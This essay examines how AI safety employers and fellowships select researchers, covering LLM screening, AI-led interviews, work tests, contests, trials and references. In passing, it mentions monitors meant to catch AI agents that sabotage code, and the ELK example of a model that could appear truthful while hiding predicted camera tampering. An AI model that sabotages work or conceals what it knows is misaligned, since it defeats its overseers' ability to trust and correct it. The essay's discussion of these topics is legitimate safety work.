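If the most important safety work has to happen in the next few years, missing a good candidate and making a bad hire both seem worse to me. A good researcher who gets in on the third attempt has lost much of the time in which they could have helped, and a team can't get back the year its best researcher spent supervising someone who never became productive.

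### The case for caution

Scarce supervision is the main reason C is high. A weak junior takes up supervision time that would otherwise go to a better one, so a bad hire can have much the same effect as a missed candidate. Dismissal raises C further because managers put it off and colleagues find it upsetting, and a small team may keep the wrong person for a year or more. Even a recruiter in effective altruism who thinks its organisations miss too many good people agrees that, in hiring generally, a bad hire does more harm than a missed candidate.

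Bad research can also do harm outside the team. If someone wrongly reports that a monitoring method catches AI agents that sabotage code, a company may rely on it and drop a safeguard that worked. Colleagues can test a claim like that fairly quickly, but a mistaken theory may mislead them for years. Good theorists are also the hardest candidates to recognise, so employers hiring for theory are the most likely to miss someone brilliant and have the most reason to worry about hiring someone who is wrong.

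Another team may hire a missed candidate, so the field doesn't necessarily lose them. Most of the scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant stayed in research, but they already had research careers. A software engineer whom three fellowships reject can keep a well-paid job in software and never work in AI safety.

Missing a good candidate matters less to the employer than to the field as a whole. The employer bears nearly all the harm of a bad hire, in salary, supervision and awkward conversations. When it misses somebody good, it loses one possible colleague it never knew about, while the rest of the loss falls on the candidate and everyone who would have used their research. An employer acting in its own interest will therefore tend to be stricter than is best for the field, even if it estimates every candidate's chances correctly.

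Funders could correct some of this by paying for extra places and supervisors. The argument for taking more risks is strongest for fellowships, because they end on a fixed date, and by then a mentor has seen the person work. It is much weaker for a permanent post leading a team, where a bad choice can also waste several other people's time.

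## Assessing more people for the same effort

An employer that can't spend more staff hours on assessment can still consider more people if each assessment takes less time, or if another employer has already assessed some of them. It can also spend the same hours on different people.

### Language models as screeners

For the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a language model screened applicants at the first two gates. It also recommended whether mentors should consider each applicant for each stream. Mentors saw these recommendations and were free to ignore them.

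MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 pairs of an applicant and a stream they had applied to.

| Model's recommendation | Pairs | Ranked by mentors | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean reject | 801 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Strong reject | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Mentors ranked 257 of the pairs, and the model had recommended 251 of those, a recall of 97.7%. Its precision, the share of its recommendations that mentors went on to rank, was only 3.0%. This is mostly because many streams rank about five people out of 200 or 300, so any generous screen will have low precision.

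The recall is the less impressive figure, because the model recommended 91% of all pairs and assigning the same labels at random would have given a recall of about 91%. Advancing everybody would have given a precision of 2.8%. The labels are still somewhat informative, since mentors ranked "strong advance" pairs nearly three times as often as "lean advance" ones. The table gives an AUC of about 0.64, though mentors had read the labels, which may have inflated the agreement. The model also did worse where it was stricter. In one stream it rejected 242 of 295 applicants, including two of the five the mentors ranked.

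None of this measures how well the two gates work, because MATS compared only people who had reached the mentors. To find out how many good candidates the gates remove, MATS could send mentors a random sample of the 1,399 people removed, without telling them which applicants those were. If mentors ranked none of 100 such people, MATS could be fairly confident that they would rank fewer than 3% of everyone removed, or about 40 people. At three hours each, assessing the 100 would take 300 hours of mentors' time.

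Whether a model can replace human reviewers is a separate question. In MATS's test on old applications, a model's counts of "familiar", "applied" and "expert" skills explained about 5% of the variance in mentors' ratings, while human reviewers' scores explained about 17%. Adding the counts to the human scores made no clear difference to the variance explained, after allowing for chance.

As MATS points out, the test was not a fair measure of the model, because the 2026 system also graded research skills, programming, mathematics and soft skills, and MATS never ran that part on the old applications. The test was probably somewhat unfair to the reviewers too. Their scores had helped decide who became a fellow, so range restriction would have weakened those scores as predictors more than it weakened the counts. Running the full system on a few hundred old applications would cost very little,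 and MATS should probably do it before using the score to remove another thousand people.

### Whom an automated screen favours

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of profiles for about 6,000 entry-level American jobs. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively white or distinctively Black. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved profiles with white names 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

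Small average gaps can hide many arbitrary decisions. Among the newer models, changing only the name changed the answer in 2% to 15% of pairs, and most of those changes cancelled out. An applicant near the line may pass or fail because of their name. Gao and colleagues made the models answer in one word without reasoning, so a screen in which the model works through a rubric may be more consistent.

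The design of the screen also affects who passes. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared a single judgement by a model with an exchange between two AI agents, one for the candidate and one for the employer. The two methods passed similar numbers of applications, but not the same ones, and some selections changed when the researchers repeated the procedure. The résumés were artificial, and the results don't show which method chose better people. Still, an employer could run its screen three times and keep anyone who passes at least once, which takes almost no extra effort apart from assessing a longer list at the next stage.

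Models also favor their own writing when assessing candidates. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common, and had several models produce their own versions. When the same models evaluated the résumés, most of them strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after controlling for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé, or having several models vote, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%.

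Those models are now old, and nobody seems to have tested for this preference in AI safety applications. At MATS, a model did the first scoring, and mentors then ranked people whose answers looked AI-written less often than others. If the model has this preference, applicants might lose points in the first scoring for writing every word themselves, or later with mentors for letting a model write. MATS could check by having its model grade the same past applications before and after an AI rewrite.

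### Interviews led by AI

Unlike screening, which uses only what the applicant sent in, an interview can produce new evidence. This helps people whose applications contain little, but an interview normally takes up an interviewer's time.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested AI interviewers at a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same guide as the human interviewers and could ask its own follow-up questions. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with the applicant's standardised test results, and decided whether to make an offer.

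Recruiters made offers to 9.7% of applicants in the AI group and 8.7% in the human group. People in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Transcripts suggest the AI covered the required topics more consistently. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI, and they tended to have lower test scores than those who chose a human. About 5% of the people assigned to the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to it.

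A later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the extra hires were no less productive, although a review of AI recruitment, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), calls the productivity result narrower than the others. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.)

These results transfer poorly to research. The firm hired everyone who seemed good enough, so better interviews could lead to more offers. A fellowship with 126 places would make 126 offers either way, and would gain only if the interviews helped it choose different people. Staying for a month is also a low standard for judging a researcher. A ten-minute conversation about experience and career goals is far easier to standardise than one about whether an experiment was worth running.

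The experiment also shows that evaluators can be the bottleneck. Among people hired remotely, the AI group got interviews sooner, but the median wait from interview to offer rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days because recruiters took longer to review conversations they hadn't taken part in. Overall, the process took slightly longer. An overworked mentor with 500 transcripts to read might be even slower.

The savings per interview would be much larger in research, though. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview costs roughly $1.30 with the AI and $2.48 with a recruiter in a low-wage market. The AI also has a $10,000 setup fee, so the firm would need about 8,500 interviews to break even. A half-hour interview by a researcher who earns $200 an hour costs $100, so replacing about 100 of them would cover the fee. This assumes that nobody has to spend the saved half hour reading the transcript.

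*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied jobs closer to AI safety, including a machine learning engineering post. Applicants had a 30 to 40 minute AI interview with a short coding task. In one experiment, all 1,108 candidates took this interview, but only some recruiters saw the results. Those recruiters' finalists passed a later human interview 46% of the time, against 29% for finalists chosen from résumés and an automated résumé score. The interviewers didn't know which group each finalist was in.

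The difference is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from tiny to very large. A second experiment, in a normal hiring round, found a difference of 20 points with a standard error of 11.8, which is compatible with no effect. Two of the researchers also work for the platform that supplied the interviewer. But the pattern is what we would expect if AI interviews provided missing information. Recruiters who saw the results chose people with weaker résumé scores and stronger demonstrated skills. In the platform's older records, the interview raised the AUC for predicting a pass from 0.62 to 0.79 among junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 among others.

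This takes up applicants' time. In the second experiment, only a quarter of the 25,536 people invited completed the interview, and they spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in total for 35 places on the shortlist. Aka and colleagues think that those who dropped out were mostly less keen to find a new job. But they also report that *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found that requiring a recorded interview that an AI would assess cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were the most likely to leave. A senior engineer with a good job may well decide that talking to a machine isn't worth the trouble, so it seems safer to offer such an interview as a second chance to people the form would have excluded.

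An interview like this could help check applicants' public work in AI safety. That now takes a conversation, because an AI could have done the project. An agent could ask each applicant why they chose a particular control experiment and what result would have changed their mind, but a researcher would still have to judge the answers.

### A bonus for uncertainty

The remedies so far help an employer judge people with less effort. An employer can also use some of its interviews to test its beliefs about applicants. If it never interviews physicists, for example, it won't learn how well they do, and a model trained on its past hires will keep rejecting them.

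Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the money between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. One solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which ranks each option by an optimistic estimate of its value:

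score = predicted chance of success + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

The second term is the exploration bonus, which is larger for applicants whose backgrounds differ from those of people the employer has already tried.

Suppose an employer predicts that applicant A, a machine learning student, has a 30% chance of success. The employer has seen many such students, so its uncertainty is only 4 percentage points. Applicant B is a physicist with a predicted chance of 22% and an uncertainty of 10 points. A scores 30 + 1.96 × 4, or about 38, and B scores 22 + 1.96 × 10, or about 42, so the employer interviews B first.

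The bonus shrinks as the employer learns how often people like B succeed. If it tries 20 physicists like B and three succeed, its estimate falls to about 18% and the uncertainty to 6 points. The next physicist then scores about 31 and ranks behind A. If eight succeed instead, the estimate rises to about 32%, and the next physicist scores about 47 and still ranks ahead of A, even with the smaller bonus.

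Interviewing B could be worthwhile for what it reveals about later physicists, even if B is a weak candidate whom the employer expects to reject. In Pandora's problem, by contrast, a box is worth opening because of the spread in its own possible values.

Li and colleagues applied the rule to 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about a tenth of the people it interviewed. The table compares the company's recruiters with two algorithms that learned from its earlier interviews.

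| Who chooses the interviewees | Share later hired | Share Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Prediction alone | 32% | 4.2% |
| Prediction plus exploration bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms did far better than the recruiters, and the one with the bonus also chose a much more varied group. When Li and colleagues instead made the prediction-only algorithm choose a group that matched the mix of the applicant pool, its success rate fell to about 10%. They think it fell because the algorithm had to take roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch of 100, whether or not that batch contained a good one.

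These interviews never took place, so Li and colleagues estimated how the algorithms' choices would have done by looking at similar people whom the company did interview. A candidate counted as a success if the company made an offer and the candidate accepted, so an algorithm could do well by learning the company's prejudices. Only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings.

Over the 16 months studied, the algorithm with the bonus also had a slightly lower success rate than prediction alone. But in simulations where one group of applicants was improving, it detected the improvement sooner. The simulations may be the better guide to AI safety, where coding agents are changing which skills matter and old hiring records go out of date quickly.

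However, exploration yields information slowly in a small field. If MATS took ten physicists and four did very well, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. Exploration also depends on recognising success. If MATS admitted a mathematician whose theory no mentor could judge, it would mostly learn how mentors rate people they don't understand.

Assessors can use a similar method to decide how closely to look at each applicant. In *Making the Cut*, Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2019) divided a fixed budget between résumé reviews, phone interviews and visits, using data from a large American graduate programme in computer science. In simulations, their method chose better students than the existing process, or did as well on a smaller budget. In AI safety, this might mean interviewing a clear favourite once and a hard-to-judge candidate three times.

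### Random places

A lottery is simpler and needs no model of who is unusual. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 50 places and a score that correlates 0.5 with ability, an employer could fill its last few places by drawing names at random instead of taking the next people on the list.

| How the employer fills one of its last places | Average ability (standard deviations) | Chance that the person is among the 50 strongest |
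|---|---|---|
| Next person on the list | 0.8 | 17% |
| Random draw from those ranked 51st to 200th | 0.6 | 11% |
| Random draw from everyone ranked below 50th | −0.1 | 4% |

Random places are therefore a poor way to find hidden talent, though drawing from a decent shortlist does fairly little harm. They are useful for measuring how well scores predict work. People admitted by lottery haven't passed the usual selection, so an employer that compares their scores with their later work avoids most of the range restriction that makes the MATS coding results so hard to interpret. An exploration bonus is less useful for this because it deliberately picks unusual people.

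A single reviewer's enthusiasm was hardly a better guide to rejected conference papers than chance, so letting each interviewer choose a high-variance candidate may work little better than a lottery, though it sounds more promising. An employer that wants to take risks on people should probably choose types of applicant it knows little about, and record how they turn out.

Both methods work better for deciding who advances to the next stage than for making the final decision. Advancing 50 extra people takes perhaps 150 hours, while admitting one weak fellow can take up a mentor's whole summer.

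### Common applications and runners-up

MATS already runs something close to a joint hiring round. Applicants fill in one form and take one set of tests, then apply to many streams. The 9,143 pairs of applicant and stream in the table of recommendations came from 1,059 people, or almost nine streams each. (Elsewhere, MATS counts only 804 people as reaching the mentors, and the reason for the difference isn't clear.) One successful applicant to a later round needed six hours for the form and tests, so repeating them for nine separate employers would have taken 54 hours.

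Outside such programmes, employers mostly start again for each post. Ball argued in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* that employers could take 10 to 15 names from the job-seekers' directory run by High Impact Professionals, interview a handful and make an offer. A hiring manager replied that no single search can find the best fit for every conceivable job, and that even a list of top candidates needs more screening. The manager considered the directory a valuable supplement to open rounds but not a replacement, and preferred open rounds because they give people outside the employer's network a chance.

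Referring runners-up to other employers avoids part of this problem, because someone has already assessed them. If scores correlate 0.5 with ability, the person ranked second out of 1,000 has about a 45% chance of being better than the person ranked first. With the candidate's permission, an employer could tell others that it ranked this person second of 670 and would have hired them if it had had another post. This would give a candidate without connections a calibrated reference from an ordinary application.

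Employers have little reason to write such notes. The candidate and the next employer get nearly all the benefit, and the first employer may want to hire the same person in six months. The next employer may also wonder what was wrong with someone the first one turned down.

The incentives are similar for a common test. Suppose it takes 600 hours to build and saves 20 employers 50 hours each. Together they would save 1,000 hours, but an employer that built it alone would lose 550, so each would do best to wait for another to build it. They would also have to agree on what to test, which is hard when even MATS mentors want different things.

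According to a professional trying to enter AI safety, the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship gave graduates in any subject one national assessment of writing, analysis and communication. Those who passed were eligible at every federal agency and had two paid years to see whether they fitted. Because the agencies all belonged to one government, it could pay for the assessment and benefit from the savings. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is a large funder, which already pays for hiring at many organisations.

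### One mistake repeated everywhere

Separate hiring rounds waste a lot of time, but they give an applicant several independent chances. Suppose an able candidate has a 30% chance of passing each of five employers' assessments. If the employers' mistakes are unrelated, all five reject the candidate about 17% of the time. If they share one assessment of the same quality, all five reject the candidate 70% of the time. The shared assessment would have to pass 83% of able candidates to miss as few of them as the five separate assessments do.

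MATS made this tradeoff when it centralised its review in 2026. Before that, an applicant misjudged by one stream could usually still be considered by the others. Now an applicant whose central score is too low can be ruled out of every stream at once. MATS let Neel Nanda run a separate process alongside its own, which is probably how several of his trainees were ranked after failing the central review.

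Employers can also share a mistake without meaning to. Gao and colleagues report that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. AI safety organisations that give the same language model similar instructions could reject the same people for the same bad reason, while each believes it has made its own decision. The differences between single-judgement and two-agent screening suggest that even small organisations could avoid some of these shared mistakes by building their screens differently.

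A common application is much less risky if employers share applicants' answers and test results but judge them separately. Each employer could choose its own pass mark and give mathematics or programming whatever weight its work requires. Applicants would still fill in only one form. Employers would save less effort than if they also shared the judging, but an able applicant whom one of them misjudged would still have a chance with the rest.

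## Work tests, trials and contests that create new evidence

A common application saves time, but it does little for someone who has never had the chance to do research. An employer can give that person a task and judge the result. These tasks range from a two-hour test to several years of funded work. Longer tasks generally reveal more, but fewer people can take part.

### A take-home test that AI kept beating

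One of the best-documented short tests is Anthropic's test for performance engineers, who speed up the code that trains and runs AI models. They aren't safety researchers, but safety employers also set coding tests and have the same trouble with AI. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, 2026) describes three versions of the test. In the original, candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and the simulator counted the clock cycles each solution needed.

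Hume designed the test in two weeks, and about 1,000 people took it over the next year and a half, so the design time was roughly five minutes per candidate. It required no knowledge of machine learning. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees with little experience on paper, and Anthropic hired them because of their scores. One early candidate who scored far above everyone else soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. These cases suggest that a high score is some evidence of ability on the job, but Hume gives no correlation between scores and later performance, and nobody knows how the low scorers would have done.

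By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Anthropic's model, Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the time limit. Hume made a new version of the test that began where that model started to struggle, and cut the limit to two hours because candidates had been delayed by weeks trying to find four free hours. The new version worked for several months. Then Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, and by the end of the second hour it had matched the best human score, which came from someone who had used Claude heavily.

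AI can make a test a less accurate measure of skill even if nobody cheats. Suppose a score is the sum of skill and luck, each with a standard deviation of 1, so scores correlate 0.71 with skill. If candidates hand most of the work to the same AI, and their own skill affects the score only half as much, the correlation falls to 0.45.

Hume rejected some colleagues' suggestion to ban AI, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work. Requiring candidates to do much better than Claude alone also looked unpromising, because people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem and would struggle to keep up with Claude. Hume then tried a harder problem from real work at Anthropic, but Claude solved that too, probably because its training data contained many similar problems. Hume settled on a set of odd puzzles in a tiny, very restrictive programming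 language.

The puzzles look less like the job, which is a drawback because tests close to the job tend to predict best in other occupations. Candidates with better past work tended to score higher in early results. That is encouraging, but employers need the test most for candidates with no past work. Much stronger AI models have come out since Hume wondered how long the puzzles would remain useful.

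Anthropic bars candidates from using AI on take-home tests unless told otherwise (*How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, 2025). On an unsupervised test, this puts honest candidates at a disadvantage against anyone who ignores the rule. Employers that keep such a ban should probably ask candidates to explain their solutions afterwards, although this takes up some of the time the test was supposed to save.

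### Twelve hours of research

Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. He also mentors a stream at MATS, where he asks applicants to do a small research project of their own. The project can show whether they choose good research questions, which a coding puzzle can't.

*I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (Nanda, 2025) describes a work test in which applicants choose a problem in interpretability, spend about 12 hours on it (20 at most), and send a write-up. They can spend up to two more hours on a summary, and general study beforehand doesn't count towards the limit. Applicants may submit research they have already done, but Nanda holds it to a higher standard. He strongly recommends using language models, because he wants to know how good a researcher each applicant would be with the tools they would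 use in practice. However, he rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output.

His ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. He looks for technical skill, clear writing, research taste, scepticism and pragmatism. He will consider any problem but prefers ones close to his current interests, and he publishes a long list of suggestions so that outsiders can learn what those interests are without knowing anyone in the field.

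About 32 people then enter a five-week paid online programme. They spend three weeks studying and trying small projects part-time, then two weeks doing full-time research in pairs. About eight advance to the 12-week research phase, based mainly on their work in those two weeks. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same numbers for summer 2026, with applications due on 23 December and the research phase starting in June.

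Some people without much of a record are admitted. In one 2025 cohort, five of the eight scholars had minimal experience of interpretability. Nanda lists 33 scholars from four recent cohorts. Ten were machine learning PhD students, recent graduates or postdocs, and the others included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two financial traders. Almost all the scholars in these cohorts published at least one conference paper as joint first author.

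Those papers are only weak evidence that the selection works. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week and sees his main job as lending them his research taste, so his supervision may explain much of their success. He also calls his assessments "super noisy".

Working in pairs makes the results harder to interpret. If partners' abilities were unrelated and a project's quality were exactly their average, quality would correlate only 0.71 with either partner's ability. Changing partners halfway through would help, but each pair would have only a week. The 12-hour limit is also hard to check, and applicants with free time can study for months beforehand.

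The project is still more useful to ask for than another essay. Nanda says that applicants often learn a lot and are surprised by how much they can do, and that some rejected applicants enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue research. Applicants also finish with work they can show to others.

Other mentors also use evidence from the five weeks. In the 2025 cohort, five people whom Nanda did not take into the research phase found other MATS mentors through taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten people write papers based on their projects. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar who now works for Nanda and mentors his own stream, offers interviews to people from the research sprint whom Nanda can't take, according to the MATS page *Arthur Conmy*. One trial can therefore give a candidate several chances, if the other evaluators don't all defer to the first.

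### Open contests

Anyone can enter an open contest, so the organiser can pay for good ideas without deciding in advance who is likely to have them. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting truthful answers from an AI model when it has information that people can't check.

ARC's example is a model that is given the start of a video and predicts what happens next. The model may predict that someone will tamper with the camera so that everything still looks fine. People can train it to answer questions about the scene, but only with answers they believe are right. A model that reports what it has predicted can therefore look the same in training as one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. ARC had found a way that each training method it considered could fail.

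Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants could win money without solving the problem. A training method qualified for $5,000 if it survived all the counterexamples that ARC had already described. The maximum prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that was either sufficiently promising or needed a new idea to break.

This is a clever way to judge work when nobody knows the right answer. The evaluator only has to check a proposal against a list of known failures, which is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar theory will make AI safe. Judging still takes expertise, since the rules weren't completely precise and ARC decided the awards at its own discretion. An idea that avoids every known failure also isn't necessarily important.

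In the first round of its ELK contest, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Over the whole contest it received 197 proposals. None won $50,000, but 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

That is about $1,400 per proposal on average, but 141 of the 197 earned nothing. A contest therefore moves most of the financial risk to the entrants, and people with savings can bear it more easily. ARC reduced the risk a little by offering to tell entrants, as time allowed, whether their rough outlines were on track. It also encouraged basic questions, because a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand ARC's research well enough to contribute.

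ARC doesn't seem to have published how many entrants it hired, so the contest's value for recruiting is hard to judge. The largest first-round award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, who by 2026 was a mentor in the Anthropic Fellows Program. He might have had the same career without the prize. ARC could learn more by checking whether people who narrowly won $5,000 were more likely to be working in AI safety a few years later than people who received only an honourable mention.

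Contests can also discourage people. An earlier prize for alignment research received about 30 fewer entries in a later round than in its first. One entrant said they felt discouraged because the winners' work looked more polished than anything they could hope to produce. Publishing a few rough winning entries that contain a good idea might help.

### Trials and fellowships

A contest shows an evaluator someone's best idea, but very little about what that person is like to work with. Some employers told MATS they would like four-week work trials designed purely for hiring. They could then screen four to five times as many people as a fellowship does, but the trials would produce less research.

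Suppose a team can observe either 10 people for three months or 45 people for four weeks, and hires whoever seems best. If its judgement after three months correlates 0.7 with ability, the person it hires will on average be 1.08 standard deviations above the group's mean. With 45 people, a correlation of 0.5 gives about the same result (1.10), so the four-week trial can be a good deal less accurate and still find equally good people. The correlation would have to be somewhat higher than 0.5 if the extra 35 people came from further down the list of applicants.

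Four weeks would probably have been too short for Open Philanthropy's 2018 trial. Employers told MATS that even three months is often too short to reliably distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. MATS acknowledges that this is in tension with the wish for four-week trials. However, a team might reasonably use a short trial to find people who can carry out experiments and a longer one to find people who can decide which experiments to run.

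A longer trial may not show whether a candidate can work independently if the mentor keeps making the important decisions. Anthropic says that mentors in its Fellows Program pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it closely with their mentor. A fellow can publish a good paper this way without having to find a research question alone. A month in which the mentor gave no advice about what to do next would probably be more informative than another three months of the usual arrangement. MATS says that about 75% of its fellows continue into a funded extension of six to 12 months, which is long enough to include such a month.

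Independence is likely to become more important. Employers now mainly want people who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, but most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years.

Some employers also want fellows to work in large shared codebases like those at AI companies. Outsiders can't show they are good at this, because the companies' code is private. A fellowship could let them submit changes to a big project and respond to other engineers' objections, which would produce evidence that papers and coding tests don't.

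The Anthropic Fellows Program is a long trial that can lead to a job. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts had received a full-time offer. In an April advertisement, Anthropic (2026) gave the figure as 25% to 50%, presumably because it varies between cohorts.

These figures show that a fellowship is a real route into the company, but not that it picks the right people. Anthropic hasn't said whether the fellows it hired do better than people it hired in the usual way. It also selects fellows carefully, so it already knows something about them before they start.

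The programme is expensive as a hiring test. Each fellow receives $3,850 a week for four months, or about $67,000, plus around $15,000 a month for computing, which brings the total to roughly $127,000. If 35% of fellows join Anthropic, as in past cohorts, the programme costs about $360,000 per person hired, not counting mentors' time. This is about a year's pay at the bottom of the range for Anthropic's alignment researchers. But fellows also do research, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. If the research alone is worth the money, Anthropic learns about the fellows at no extra cost.

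### Paying for years of original work

Even four months of observation may show very little about someone who might start a new line of theory. One alignment researcher has suggested paying newcomers to investigate the problem from scratch for one to four years, and considers this the obvious, though expensive, way to test whether someone can contribute.

The usual alternative is to work up through more ordinary technical research. That may put off experienced people from other fields, and may also change them. The researcher had advised about ten people to take some job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from first principles, but didn't know whether this had worked for any of them. The researcher suspected that people who try it mostly adopt their employer's opinions or run out of energy for anything else.

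MATS says it pays its fellows $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals. Supporting ten newcomers for two years at that rate would cost about $1.5 million in stipends. If one of them turned out to be excellent, the money might be well spent, but a funder would need to be fairly confident that at least one would be.

In practice it could cost much less, because people often realise quickly that they aren't making progress. If seven of the ten stopped after six months, it would cost about $730,000. A funder could encourage people to stop early by promising a few months' pay to anyone who decides to leave, so that nobody has to fake progress to pay the rent.

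The bigger difficulty is deciding who has succeeded, since evaluators who disagree about what counts as progress may still disagree after seeing two years of work. Long grants are therefore most promising when the funder can name someone in advance who can recognise good work in that area.

### Who cannot afford a trial

Trials let people without a track record produce new work as evidence, but only if they can take part. The last two weeks of Nanda's five-week programme are full-time, and for the summer 2026 cohort they fell in late February and early March, during term at most universities. Nanda warns that people with full-time jobs may find it difficult to make time. Most events take place between 5 and 8 pm UK time, which is inconvenient for people in Asia, although he says the events aren't essential.

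Pay removes some of the obstacles. Anthropic's stipend is equivalent to about $200,000 a year. MATS pays the equivalent of about $77,000 a year but also covers housing, food, travel and, where needed, a J-1 visa for the United States. Roughly half of its fellows are international. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, so an engineer whose right to work in the United States depends on their current employer would usually be ineligible.

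For many experienced people, leaving a permanent job is the greater sacrifice. If 25% to 50% of fellows receive an offer from Anthropic, at least half finish without one, although some of them find safety work elsewhere. A 23-year-old can take that chance fairly easily, but someone with two children and a mortgage may sensibly refuse, even if they would have been among the best researchers in the group.

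Short tests are better for candidates with jobs, who can do 12 hours of research over two weekends. An employer could also spread a trial over several months of evenings, or arrange for a candidate to take unpaid leave from their job. Evening trials would take longer and mentors might find them inconvenient, but they would reach some experienced people who have no other way to show what they can do.

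### How a reference travels

Without references, every new employer has to repeat the trial. Employers told MATS that calibrated references are useful but generic academic ones are of little use, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". They suggested that mentors give each departing fellow a structured assessment of qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence.

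A referee's marking habits matter a lot. Suppose 20% of fellows would do a certain job well. One mentor gives every fellow top marks. Another gives them to 60% of those who would do the job well and 5% of the others.

| Referee | Chance that a fellow with top marks would do the job well |
|---|---|
| Known to praise everyone | 20% |
| Known to be strict | 75% |
| Unknown, and equally likely to be either | 28% |

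A strict mentor's top mark is strong evidence, but only for an employer who knows that the mentor is strict. The same mark from a stranger raises the fellow's chances only from 20% to 28%. Relying on references therefore favours insiders even when referees are honest and employers reason correctly. A brilliant student in São Paulo may have a professor as strict as any in Berkeley, but employers in Berkeley don't know that.

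Applicants also struggle to get a calibrated reference if they have not already been selected. MATS tells applicants that strong, specific references from known researchers or other reputable professionals are significant evidence of fit, and recommends joining research programmes to gain experience, but those programmes also have to select people. A work test that ignores references, like Nanda's, gives outsiders a way to earn their first one.

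After studying its summer 2026 round, MATS recommended telling mentors which applicants had a referee at an AI safety organisation. This would be easy, but mentors would learn only whom an applicant knows, not what the referee thinks. It would make more sense to show mentors what the referee wrote, along with the marks that referee had given other people.

A structured assessment could also make a mentor's judgement more useful to employers who don't know the mentor. If MATS attached a record of all the marks the mentor had given to each assessment, an employer could see whether a 9 out of 10 was unusual for that mentor. Adding how fellows with those marks later turned out would be even more useful. A separate mark for each quality might add less than employers hope, because one overall impression already accounts for most of the variation in mentors' ratings. Specific questions, such as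 how often the fellow chose the next experiment without help, may be harder to answer from a general impression.

Mentors might also become more generous if they knew their marks would determine who got a job. Requiring them to rank their fellows would prevent this, but it would be unfair to the third-best person in an exceptional group. A bad assessment could also hurt someone's prospects for years. For example, a public record of Beth Barnes's early setbacks might have kept her from getting another chance.

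Letting fellows decide whether to share their assessments would protect them only partly. If those with the best marks shared theirs, employers would infer that the rest had done worse. Fellows with slightly above-average marks would then want to share theirs too, and eventually keeping quiet would look almost as bad as a poor mark. Having assessments expire after about two years would better protect people who improve late.

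### Why employers try out too few newcomers

Trials and detailed references help the whole field, but the employer that provides them pays most of the cost. Let c be the net cost of trying out a newcomer, p the chance that the newcomer turns out to be good, V the extra value of a good researcher's later work, and s the share of that value that the employer keeps. The trial is worthwhile for the field if pV > c, but the employer gains only if

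spV > c

Suppose a trial costs $150,000, one newcomer in five is good, and a good one produces $1 million of extra value. The trial produces $200,000 of value on average, so it is worthwhile for the field as a whole. But if good researchers soon leave for better-paid jobs or negotiate large raises, the employer may keep only half of that value. It would then expect to get back $100,000, less than the trial costs, so it hires someone with a track record instead. The employer would need to keep at least 75% of the value to cover the cost of the trial.

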